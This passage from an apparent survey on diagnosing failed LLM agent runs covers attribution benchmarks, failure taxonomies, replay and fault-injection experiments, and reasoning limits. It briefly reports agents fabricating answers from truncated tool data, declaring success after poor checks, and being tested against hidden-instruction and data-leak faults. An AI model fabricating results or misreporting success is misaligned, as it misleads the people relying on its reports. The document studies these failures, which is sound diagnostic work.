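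| Method | Who&When, 184 runs | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | LongRCA Bench, 1,140 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 14.7–17.9 | 68.3–71.7 | 7.6 |
| Step by step | 22.3–27.2 | 66.0–71.7 | 5.3 |
| Binary search | 31.5–37.5 | 64.3–70.3 | 3.4 |
| DeFA | 48.9–52.7 | 76.3–80.3 | Not tested |
| RCTA | – | Not tested | 24.1 |

Run length probably explains part of the difference between columns. The average run has 7.5 steps in Who&When Pro, 22 in Who&When and 156 in LongRCA Bench. But the tasks and the way the errors arose also differ, so we can't attribute the whole drop to length.

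DeFA's lead on Who&When comes mostly from naming the exact step. If an answer within three steps of the right one counts, reading the log all at once scores 61 to 73 percent and DeFA scores 69 to 72. A developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway therefore gains much less from DeFA than the exact scores suggest. Its diagnoses still seem useful. When Deng and colleagues fed them into a system that writes advice for agents from past runs, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with the system's usual version.

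These scores are safer to compare within a paper than between papers. Zhang and colleagues tested the simple baselines on the same 184 Who&When runs, and all of them scored at least 30 percent, about twice what Deng and colleagues report for reading the whole run at once. The model was different, and such details evidently matter a lot. Tracing dependencies also does not guarantee success. FALAT, which also traces them, came last of the six methods on LongRCA Bench, at 2.8 percent.

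Finding the responsible agent is easier than finding the step, but the scores make the methods look better than they are. RCTA named the right role in 51.1 percent of LongRCA runs. Always guessing the role most often at fault in each of the benchmark's five sources would have been right in 40.3 percent.

### Searching again when the log is long

A model reading a very long log tends to settle on the first step that could plausibly have caused the failure. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduced *Continual Search*, a method that prompts the model over several turns to challenge its current answer and look at evidence it hasn't yet read. As a control, they asked the same model only to reconsider its answer.

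They tested this on 50 failures with a median log of 286,000 tokens, asking the model to name the type of the first consequential error. Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.471 to 0.608 with continual search and only to 0.479 with reconsideration. With GPT-5.5, both approaches reached 0.569, so on this set only Opus gained more from looking for new evidence than from reconsidering. The evidence for continual search is stronger on TRAIL, a set of 148 runs with shorter logs, where it beat reconsideration with both models. On TRAIL, taking a majority vote over four independent readings by Opus cost nearly twice as much as continual search and did worse than a single reading.

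Extra turns lower scores on short logs. Raj and colleagues tested 126 of the Who&When runs, which had a median length of 2,400 tokens. GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.516 after one reading to 0.437 after four turns of continual search, and Opus's fell from 0.373 to 0.349. The model had already read nearly all of the log, so the instruction to challenge its answer mostly led it to abandon correct ones. The method is therefore better suited to logs that a model can't take in on one reading.

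### What the failure categories point to

Besides locating the error, an annotator usually gives it a type. The best-known list, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three categories and comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) examines 142 failed runs, concentrating on how agents interact with their surroundings, such as databases and file systems. The ten failure modes in *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cover reasoning, control flow and action.

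The last column below gives a place to start looking, inferred from the definitions and the repairs that the papers propose.

| Category | Typical failures | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| MAST: system design | Repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop | Harness |
| MAST: inter-agent misalignment | Failing to ask for clarification, drifting off the task | Harness if a message was lost, otherwise the model |
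| MAST: task verification | Stopping too early, declaring success after a poor check | Model, or a harness with no independent check |
| Aegis: exploration | Missing necessary data, losing track of the current location | Environment |
| Aegis: exploitation | Miscalculating from tool output, breaking a rule, ignoring the user's instructions | Model |
| Aegis: resource exhaustion | Running out of turns or tokens | Harness limits, or an environment that needs too many calls |
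| Bi and colleagues: reasoning | Lacking information, using the wrong information, overlooking information or instructions | Model if the right information reached it, otherwise harness or environment |
| Bi and colleagues: control flow | Looping, stopping too early or too late | Harness |
| Bi and colleagues: action | Acting against its own reasoning, calling a tool wrongly, hitting a runtime error | Model for the first, tool description or model for the second, environment for the third |

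These pointers can be wrong. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 runs of an agent that diagnoses computer outages, run on three models. MAST classes loss of conversation history as a system design problem, yet it appeared in 24 percent of runs with GPT-OSS-120B, 7 percent with Kimi-K2 and none with Gemini-3-Flash. If the rest of the agent was the same, the model must have contributed to the problem.

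A failure mode can also be present without causing the failure. More than 90 percent of Kimi-K2's *successful* runs contained repeated steps, which makes sense because an engineer watching a service recover also checks the same number several times. Comparing successful and failed runs helps filter out such harmless patterns, but some cases remain unclear. For example, the same article calls incorrect verification the most prominent "fatal" flaw and later lists it among the flaws agents can recover from.

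A successful repair doesn't reliably show what caused a failure either. Song and colleagues moved common calculations and rule checks out of the agent and into the environment, made more of the environment's state visible, and bundled tool calls that usually go together. Success rates rose by an average of 6.7 to 12.5 percent with no change to the models. Some of the failures this addressed were the model's own mistakes in comparing or ranking numbers, which were convenient to fix in the environment even though the environment hadn't caused them.

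Taxonomies tend to reflect what their designers hoped to repair. Unlike Aegis, *TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues) maps failures from about 10,000 runs to skills that agents lack, such as keeping track of state, and concludes that agents need better training. A team that uses only one of these lists can easily confirm what it already suspected. Raj and colleagues' scheme is better suited to diagnosis because it allows the fault to lie with the model, harness, environment or grader. But on their 50 long failures, a single reading by Opus found only 5 percent of the benchmark defects. A second turn of continual search raised that to 50 percent, with no false alarms.

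### How far annotators agree

Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer for each run, and people often disagree about what it is. For LongRCA Bench, 22 graduate students in computer science looked for the earliest decisive error. Where two of them labelled the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3 percent of pairs and the same role in 66.1 percent. In 38.1 percent of pairs, their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then resolved the differences and dropped unclear cases. These figures make RCTA's 24.1 percent look less poor, though it was scored against the cleaned-up labels.

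*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this disagreement is legitimate. One expert may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another is happy for it to start by writing code, so they blame different steps. The paper's benchmark, MP-Bench, keeps every expert's view. Three experts independently marked each step they thought contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2 percent were marked by all three experts, and 56.1 percent were marked by just one.

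MP-Bench ranks the steps by how many experts marked them, and a model scores well if it puts the steps many experts marked near the top. On the longer runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for random ranking. Mixing models from different families raised the best score to 0.50. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made language models look bad at attribution by accepting only one answer.

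That conclusion is somewhat too strong. Their experts marked every harmful step, so some of the disagreement is about how many steps to mark. Partial credit for a ranking is also easier to get than an exact match. Still, the LongRCA annotators had a single rule and disagreed more than half the time. A developer would probably find several plausible steps, each with a reason, more useful than one confident answer.

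Some of a diagnostic tool's apparent errors come from differences in definition. Bi and colleagues' tool picks the error that best explains the bad outcome, whereas the Who&When benchmark generally marks the first mistake. With GPT-5.1, many of the tool's answers that were scored as wrong were later steps in the same chain of events. In the refund example, the tool might pick a missed check at step 9 when the benchmark's label is step 4.

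People agree much better on broader questions, such as what type of failure occurred. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports a kappa of 0.929 between annotators who used a taxonomy of failure causes on a software engineering benchmark. The best automated judge, which could run code in a sandbox, reached 0.833. Weaker judges tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task and to produce plausible but unfounded justifications for the agent's actions. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites a kappa of 0.77 between MAST's automated annotator and human experts. These figures can't be ranked against each other because they come from different tasks, but they show that high agreement on the type of failure doesn't imply agreement on the step where it happened.

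### What a label leaves open

Even if everyone agrees that the refund failed at step 4 and that the type was "wrong context" or simply "reasoning error", at least four explanations would fit either label. The database may have returned only the wrong Maria. The harness may have cut the list of results after the first entry. The model may have learned to take the first result because every name in its training examples had one match. Or the model's design may make it bad at keeping two similar records apart.

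A rerun can separate some of these explanations. The developer restores the run to just before step 4, supplies both records with their email addresses, and lets the agent continue from there several times. If the agent usually picks the right customer, the missing input was at least part of the cause. If it still picks the wrong one, it has a reasoning gap, which could come from its training or its design.

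Few published diagnoses include such a test. DeFA's final judge considers whether a corrected step would have rescued the run, but doesn't execute the correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models examine 41 papers on agent failure. One model found a single paper that restored a runnable state from the middle of a run and continued the same agent, and the other found three. *AgenTracer* shows that executed tests can also improve methods that need less compute. It used replays and injected faults to label failed runs, then trained a small model on the labels. On Who&When, that model beat much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18 percent.

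Restoring a run exactly is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with one another. But at the higher of two failure rates, they differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 states, because the snapshot had not saved the position of the random number generator. Saving that position removed every difference. Comparing the copies only with each other would not have revealed the problem, so at least one restored run should continue without any changes for comparison with the original.

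The restored state also has to match the corrected history. By step 12, the refund agent has already added a note to the wrong customer's account. If the developer corrects only the text the agent sees and resumes from step 12, the database will still contain a note that doesn't fit the corrected history. To measure the full effect of the wrong retrieval, the developer has to restart the run from before step 4, with the customer database as it was then.

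## Testing whether bad inputs caused the failure

An investigator who can restore a run to an earlier step can also change what the agent reads from then on. They can repair the suspect input in a failed run and see whether the agent now succeeds, or insert a known fault into a successful run and see whether it now fails. Engineers call the second method *fault injection*.

In the refund example, supplying both Maria Lopez records tests whether the missing record caused that failure. Deleting a record from a run that had succeeded tests whether such an omission can mislead the agent at all. A team explaining a failed run needs the first test, which repairs the input. The second, which injects a fault, is better for finding weaknesses before deployment, because the investigator knows where the fault is and can repeat it across many tasks. But an agent that fails on an injected fault may have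 failed in an earlier run for some other reason.

### What to hold fixed

AgentCheck, the workbench built by Mazumder and Lia, records every tool response during a clean run. In a second run, it replays those responses but alters only one. If the developer has a fix to try, a third run tests it against the same fault. Because the task, tools and other responses stay the same, a change in behaviour should come from the altered response or the fix. The comparison becomes less reliable once the agent takes a new path, because it may make calls that the clean run never made. AgentCheck sends those calls to the live tools, whose responses may have changed since the clean run.

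The random number generator, which disrupted Pakhomov and Nijkamp's restored runs, can also make a replay differ from the original run. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They called no model, yet only 42 replays matched the originals in printed output, database changes and verdict. When they reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched. Most of the mismatches came from the expiry times of login tokens, which rarely affected the final database. But a live agent would have read the changed text and might have acted on it.

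The investigator also has to check that the fault reached the agent. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected faults into 2,100 runs of four agents that worked with files, databases and a web server. One fault was meant to cut off part of a tool's result. In 84 of the 307 runs where it was triggered, it left the result unchanged, often because the result had only one row. Counting such runs as tests of the fault makes agents look more robust than they are.

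### Comparing repeated runs

An agent may succeed after a repair simply because it got another try. Canale and Soulis (2026) control for this in *ReplayRCA*. They restore a failed run, replace one of the agent's actions and let the agent continue five times. They then do the same with the original action, as a placebo, and subtract its success rate. Their experiment changes actions, but the same control works for inputs if the runs with the original and the repaired input start from the same restored state. They also discard unstable cases, keeping a failed run only if it succeeds in at most one of five placebo continuations, and a successful run only if it succeeds in at least four. Of 143 candidates, 103 passed.

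Five runs with each input can establish only a large effect. Suppose the refund agent succeeds four times out of five with the repaired input and once out of five with the original. If the repair made no difference and five of the ten runs were going to succeed anyway, at least four of those successes would fall among the repaired runs by chance about 10 percent of the time. All five would fall there only once in 252 times.

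Fault-injection tests also need a baseline run without faults. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and injected at most one fault per run: a timeout, a tool that disappeared, a renamed parameter, or a wrong return value that looked normal. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model on the same task.

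| Fault | What the agent received | Reported a problem | Matched a fault-free run | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Normal result | 26.8% | 63.3% | – |
| Timeout | Error message | 91.6% | 59.6% | −3.7 points |
| Missing tool | Error message | 91.2% | 39.9% | −23.4 points |
| Renamed parameter | Error message | 91.2% | 59.2% | −4.1 points |
| Corrupted value | Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | −2.9 points |

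Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task matched only 63.3 percent of the time, as the first row shows. Almost 40 percent of runs with a corrupted value didn't match a fault-free run, so the measured effect of the corruption is about three percentage points. Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery.

This baseline's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 53.1 to 73.2 percent, so the other three faults could have done moderate harm that the experiment couldn't detect. The measure also compares only the final state of the environment, so an agent that reads a wrong fuel level could report it to the user and still leave the environment in the correct state.

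Tests need repeating even when a model's temperature is set to zero, which makes it choose its most probable output. Mazumder and Lia used this setting, and 36 scenarios gave identical verdicts when rerun. Yet their weakest agent, built on Llama 3.3, passed one of ten cases with irrelevant tool responses in the main comparison and three of ten in the baseline for the fixes. A gain of one or two cases out of ten is therefore weak evidence that a fix works.

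### Visible and silent faults

Kraishan's agents reported a problem in 91.3 percent of trials when the tool returned an error, and in 58.8 percent when it returned a plausible wrong value. Even the lower figure somewhat overstates how well they detected bad values, because they also reported problems in 26.8 percent of trials where the tool call had worked.

Mazumder and Lia found a similar split across 12 fault types, with ten scenarios for each. Their five agent configurations passed between 77 and 105 of the 120 scenarios. Combining all five gives these pass rates:

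| Kind of fault | Examples | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool execution | Timeout, error code, refused permission, renamed field | 92.0% |
| Data quality | Stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty response | 47.5% |
| Security | Hidden instruction, false claim, request to leak data | 92.0% |

The type of harness seems to have mattered little here. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96 both with plain tool calls and with a harness that alternates reasoning and action. The gap between kinds of fault is harder to interpret. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves but adapted many of the others from existing benchmarks, so the data-quality scenarios may be harder.

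Kaynar and colleagues avoided that problem by altering the same tool call in three ways. When the call returned a truncated but plausible result, agents asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 35.2 percent of runs. The rate fell to 19.8 percent when the result was empty and 16.0 percent when the tool refused access. What the tool returned therefore affected the error rate, although for the smallest model the gap between a truncated result and a refusal was only four percentage points.

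Some of the answers that Kaynar and colleagues call fabrications involve no invention. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. It added up those rows correctly but wrongly assumed that they were the whole table, a mistake that a reader of the trajectory could easily miss.

### Whether more reasoning helps

Kraishan compared three *reasoning models*, which work through a problem before answering, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models reported problems 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but there was no detectable difference in recovery. The drop in reported problems was clearest for Qwen. Another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, often wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran.

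Kaynar and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning, wrong or unsupported answers rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent of runs, and from 38 to 52 percent on truncated data. The results are compatible because the studies used different methods. Kraishan compared models that had been trained differently and counted a fault as detected only if the agent mentioned it. Kaynar and colleagues kept each model the same and looked at its answers, which is a better test of whether writing out reasoning helps. Kraishan's result is a reason not to buy a reasoning model on the assumption that it will be more careful.

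### Irrelevant tables and guessed names

An input can mislead an agent even when every value in it is correct. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) examines 900 trajectories from three models working with files and databases. In one scenario, the agent had to find the revenue from a category of products, using three of the database's six tables. DeepSeek V3.1 failed 10 of 30 runs, each time because it multiplied the order amount, which was already the revenue, by a base price from an irrelevant table. The other two models also made this mistake.

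Roig attributes the error to the extra tables, which is plausible but untested. In a simpler scenario with four tables, two of them needed, DeepSeek succeeded in all 30 runs, but Granite 4 Small succeeded in only 13, compared with 19 in the more complex scenario. The scenarios also used different questions. A proper input repair would remove the irrelevant tables and change nothing else.

Granite failed in the simpler scenario for a different reason. It tended to query a table called "orders" without looking up the real name, "enterprise_orders". It often recovered after an error message but sometimes kept guessing. When it was told to inspect the database's structure first, its success rose from 13 of 30 to 30 of 30. The necessary information had already been available, so the failures came from how the agent worked and not from the database.

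A longer hint raised DeepSeek's success on a harder scenario from 52.9 to 87.5 percent, but the cause of that gain is less clear. The hint also told the agent to answer zero if a company was missing from the database. Without the hint, DeepSeek sometimes substituted a company with a similar name. That was the agent's error, but the original task didn't specify what to do when a company was missing, so part of the gain may have come from repairing the task.

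### Warnings a model leaves out

Agents sometimes overlook a problem because nothing prompts them to look for one. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman gave agents raw data files with hazards such as inconsistent units or missing periods, and scored separately whether the agents warned about the hazards and whether their numbers were right.

Chen and Arifuzzaman then put Claude Haiku 4.5 in a harness that first drafts a plan listing the goals, the likely files and the topics the answer should cover. The agent does the work, a checking step reviews the answer, and the agent retries if the check fails. The share of relevant hazards that Haiku reported rose from 0.74 to 0.90, and its average task score rose from 0.71 to 0.90. They conclude that the missing warnings were largely an *elicitation* problem, meaning that the model could give the warnings but didn't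 when working in its usual way.

The planning step accounted for 57 percent of the gain in task score, more tolerant answer parsing for 48 percent, and the retry for 6 percent. These shares total more than 100 percent because losses elsewhere offset some of the gains. Haiku often wrapped its answer in an extra layer of formatting that the original harness rejected, so much of its apparent weakness came from formatting rather than from a failure to notice hazards. The more tolerant parsing may also explain part of the rise in warnings, but its effect on them could not be measured separately.

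Two weaker models gained nothing from the harness. In the original harness, Haiku almost always reported unit problems but missed all 18 cases in which the file's format did not match the documentation.

### When a careful agent would have noticed

The census failure happened both because the record was old and because the agents ignored its year. So even when correcting an input fixes a failure, that doesn't show whether to clean the source or improve the agent.

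The best evidence for cleaning the source comes from *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026). Tao and Yin altered what data-analysis tools returned, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong shop, but left the underlying tables intact. Across 118 tasks, this lowered the success rate by 26 to 39 points, depending on the harness. In a separate experiment on 24 tasks, they had the agent either start again or review its first attempt, running each option twice per task. With correct evidence, starting again succeeded in all 48 runs and reviewing in 47. When all the relevant values stayed corrupted, both options failed in every run, because the correct values appeared nowhere the agent could look.

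General instructions to be careful have also done little against silent faults. Kraishan told two models to check whether each result was what they expected, and detection didn't improve. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value. With this instruction, wrong or unsupported answers fell from 15 to 6 percent when the system refused permission, but went from 38 to 40 percent when the data was truncated. An agent that believes its data is complete has no reason to think the instruction applies.

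A second model that monitored the agent helped only slightly on truncated data, reducing such answers from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. The monitor started working only after an error appeared, and truncation doesn't raise an error. Its final check compared the answer with what the tools had returned, so a sum of half the rows would pass if the tools had returned only that half.

One reason to improve the agent is that a team rarely controls every source it uses and can't fix faults it doesn't know about. Errors can also arise between a correct source and the agent, as they did with Tao and Yin's tables. Roig's hint worked where general warnings had failed, probably because it named a specific action that would reveal the missing fact. If prompting isn't enough, the team can train the agent on faulty tool responses.

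Checking an answer takes extra time and may work no better than running the task again. When Tao and Yin corrupted only the first relevant tool response, running the task twice and keeping the second answer raised the success rate from 0.89 to 1.00. Asking the second run to verify the first answer gave 0.90, and adding a checklist gave 0.97. All three methods roughly doubled the time taken. When later responses could also be corrupted, they found 101 runs in which the agent checked and still gave the corrupted answer. In 78 of these, every relevant follow-up check had also returned corrupted data.

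The following observations help to decide where to start.

| Observation | Repair it favours |
|---|---|
| Every source the agent can consult contains the same error | Clean the source |
| Several capable agents accept the input, and nothing in it looks wrong | Clean the source, or add a date or row count that would reveal the fault |
| The input contains a visible sign of the fault, and some agents act on it | Train or prompt the agent to check |
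| The agent recognises the fault when someone asks about it directly | Change the prompt or harness before retraining |
| Repairing one input works, but the agent fails on the same kind of fault elsewhere | Train or prompt the agent to check |
| A second call returns correct data | Add a retry and repair the connection |

The census record fits the third row, since the year was in the response and two of the five agents were not misled by the old figure. Mazumder and Lia suggest having the harness check timestamps or enforce a rule about how recent a source must be, which requires neither a clean source nor a better model. Their existing fixes did not check how recent a record was. Retrying raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from three to ten out of ten, but requesting an old record again returns the same record.

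## Testing the agent's reasoning with clean data

If an agent still fails after someone has repaired its inputs, it may have a reasoning gap. To test for one, an investigator needs a sound task, complete information, a reliable grader, and a way to make the task harder without making it less clear. Researchers often use puzzles and artificial tasks, because a short program can generate new instances at any difficulty and check every step of an answer. These instances are also unlikely to be in the training data.

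### Knowledge, planning and execution

"Reasoning" covers several abilities that can fail separately. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) defines *planning* as deciding which steps to take and in what order, *execution* as carrying them out, and *knowledge* as information about the steps and how to combine them. An agent booking a flight might plan to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose based on cost and travel time. The plan is sensible, but the agent could still fail in execution by applying a discount to the wrong flight.

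A developer can isolate one ability by supplying the others. Suppose the refund agent sees both Maria Lopez records and still picks the wrong one. The developer first adds the missing knowledge: names aren't unique, and the email address identifies the customer. If that doesn't help, the developer gives the agent a plan to compare the email address in the request with the one in each record and open the record that matches. If the agent still opens the wrong record, it has an execution problem.

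Hints can supply more than the developer intended. The rule about email addresses almost states the plan, so success after that hint doesn't clearly show whether the agent had lacked knowledge or failed to plan. Roig's instruction to inspect a database before querying it was a clearer case. It supplied one step of a plan, and Granite then succeeded in all 30 runs, so the model could evidently carry out that step.

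### A long sum, one number at a time

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that leaves only execution to the model, because a dictionary supplies the knowledge and a sequence of words supplies the plan. The dictionary is in the prompt and gives each of a set of five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result.

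One experiment tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which were told to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge.

A simple formula shows how small errors limit the length of a task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes t steps without an error with probability pᵗ. Setting this equal to the required success rate s and solving for t gives the *horizon length*:

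H = ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent with a step accuracy of 0.99 has a 50 percent chance of completing a 69-step task, and raising the accuracy to 0.999 extends that to about 693 steps. This gain of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. Under the formula, a small constant error rate is enough to cause a steep drop in success on longer tasks, without any new kind of failure.

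The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. The first assumption does not hold for Qwen3-32B. With constant step accuracy, a model whose overall accuracy fell to 50 percent by turn 15 would get at most 95.5 percent of its steps right. Qwen3-32B started well above that, so its step accuracy must have fallen during the run.

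### How mistakes lead to more mistakes

Accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own errors. To separate these two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model had added the new number correctly to its previous total, so an old error didn't automatically make the next answer wrong.

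With an entirely correct history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Adding wrong answers to the history lowered accuracy further, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. Much larger models, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they too got worse as the share of errors in the history rose. One plausible explanation is that models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

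Reasoning models did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewarded them for getting the task right instead of continuing the text. Their earlier reasoning was also missing from the prompt, which may have made each turn more independent of the last. Prompting ordinary models to reason in writing didn't remove the effect, so training probably matters, but the experiment doesn't establish which explanation is right.

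Two other remedies had mixed results. Showing ordinary models only their most recent turns helped, but only because this task requires just the latest total. An agent that must remember a spending limit from the first turn could lose it. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals helped the Gemma3 models early on but used up their context sooner. It barely helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

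Written reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Another test gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without written reasoning, no model tested got beyond six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. A team that tests a model with reasoning switched off may therefore find a gap that its deployed agent doesn't have.

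Self-conditioning may also occur in ordinary agent runs. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20 percent in GAIA, 33 percent in WebShop and 48 percent in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates because they did not rerun the agents with the early mistakes removed. A developer who can restore a run could test this by correcting the earlier mistakes in the history, updating the environment to match, and checking whether the later steps improve.

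### Moves that look best at the first step

Wang and colleagues wanted to know why greedy choice had done badly on long questions. In the graph experiments of *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, they left the planning to the agent and supplied almost everything else, including a fixed, known result for every move.

The researchers looked for traps at the first step. A trap is a move that ranks near the top on its immediate score but makes the answer unreachable or much further away, when another available move still leads to the answer. They identified traps from the graph and the scores, without using any agent's behavior. The table compares greedy choice with beam search, which keeps the eight best partial paths; lookahead, which simulates two steps; and FLARE, the researchers' own method.

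| Measure | Greedy choice | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap first | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Beam search chose traps more often than greedy choice did, probably because it ranks its paths by the same immediate scores. Forcing a correct first move had made the first three strategies perform equally well. When the researchers forced a trap instead, all three failed, so the first move matters a great deal.

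FLARE makes the agent consider what follows each move. The language model proposes up to eight actions, and FLARE simulates 16 possible continuations, each up to three steps long. The model compares and scores whole continuations, and FLARE passes each score back to the move that began that continuation. The agent takes only the best first move and plans again from its new position, so a bad estimate doesn't commit it to an entire plan.

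On the dataset with the lowest scores, FLARE raised average accuracy from 59.8 to 71.8 percent. In five of six comparisons, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did better with FLARE than GPT-4o did with greedy choice, and the sixth was practically a tie. Giving the greedy agent a larger token budget barely helped, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

Wang and colleagues also prove that greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose move A has a higher immediate score than move B, but A leads to no reward and B leads to a reward of M one step later. The greedy agent gets 0 and the best possible agent gets M, which can be as large as we like. The proof is correct, but it applies to any agent that chooses using a score that ignores later consequences. If a model's score accounted for those consequences, choosing the highest-scoring move would be a good strategy.

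So the result shows a flaw in greedy choice, which language models share only if they have to choose greedily. The experiments suggest that they don't. FLARE used the same models without retraining them, and they could often recognise a good path once the method had laid it out. Training may have much the same effect. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, an agent trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4 percent of the time, compared with 61.3 percent for a standard prompted agent and 77.8 percent for the same prompted agent with FLARE.

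The main experiments used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-era models, which are now old. FLARE also has to simulate what an action will do, which is easy in a known graph but harder when the action is sending a customer money. Wang and colleagues also prove that a planner that looks a fixed number of steps ahead can still miss a reward just beyond them.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about what caused a model's failures concerns a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may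 be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.

Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles, and reasoning models did better on medium ones. On hard puzzles, accuracy fell to zero for both. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that these models fail to develop problem-solving skills that generalise to planning tasks.

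Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet models scored zero for not solving it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also identified unsolvable starting positions. Scores on unsolvable puzzles don't measure reasoning. But models fail on solvable versions too. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, found that o4-mini, working without tools, couldn't solve the puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three, and sometimes declared a solvable puzzle impossible.

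Another explanation is that the models ran out of tokens. Lawsen estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so 64,000 tokens are enough for only 12 or 13 disks. That accounts for failures on larger puzzles, but most models collapsed before nine disks, where the solution takes only about 5,000 tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that no Tower of Hanoi answer reached a limit of 30,000 tokens and concludes that token limits were not the main constraint.

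Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit but argues that models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. If this is common, a clearer prompt might fix much of the problem. One could test this by counting how many failed answers end early and how many contain an illegal move.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. This suggests that the models know the method, but it doesn't show that they can plan, because the program is a textbook exercise they may have memorised. Shojaee and colleagues had already found that giving models an explicit algorithm didn't prevent the collapse, which also suggests that the models fail when carrying out the steps.

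Ordinary execution errors could look like a sudden collapse, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. With a constant accuracy of 99.1 percent per move, a model would solve the puzzle 76 percent of the time with five disks, 32 percent with seven and 1 percent with nine. Khan and colleagues make the same point about longer solutions. Even at 99.99 percent per move, the chance of completing 13 disks is only about 44 percent. But compounding errors don't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles.

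Khan and colleagues then let models run Python. On River Crossing with 20 pairs and a boat for four, o4-mini's first method failed in its own simulation, so it switched to another and solved the puzzle. GPT-4o also chose a bad method, but it ran the program and submitted an invalid answer. Because the tool handled execution, the models only had to choose a method and check it. These were individual sessions, so we can't infer from them how often either model would succeed.

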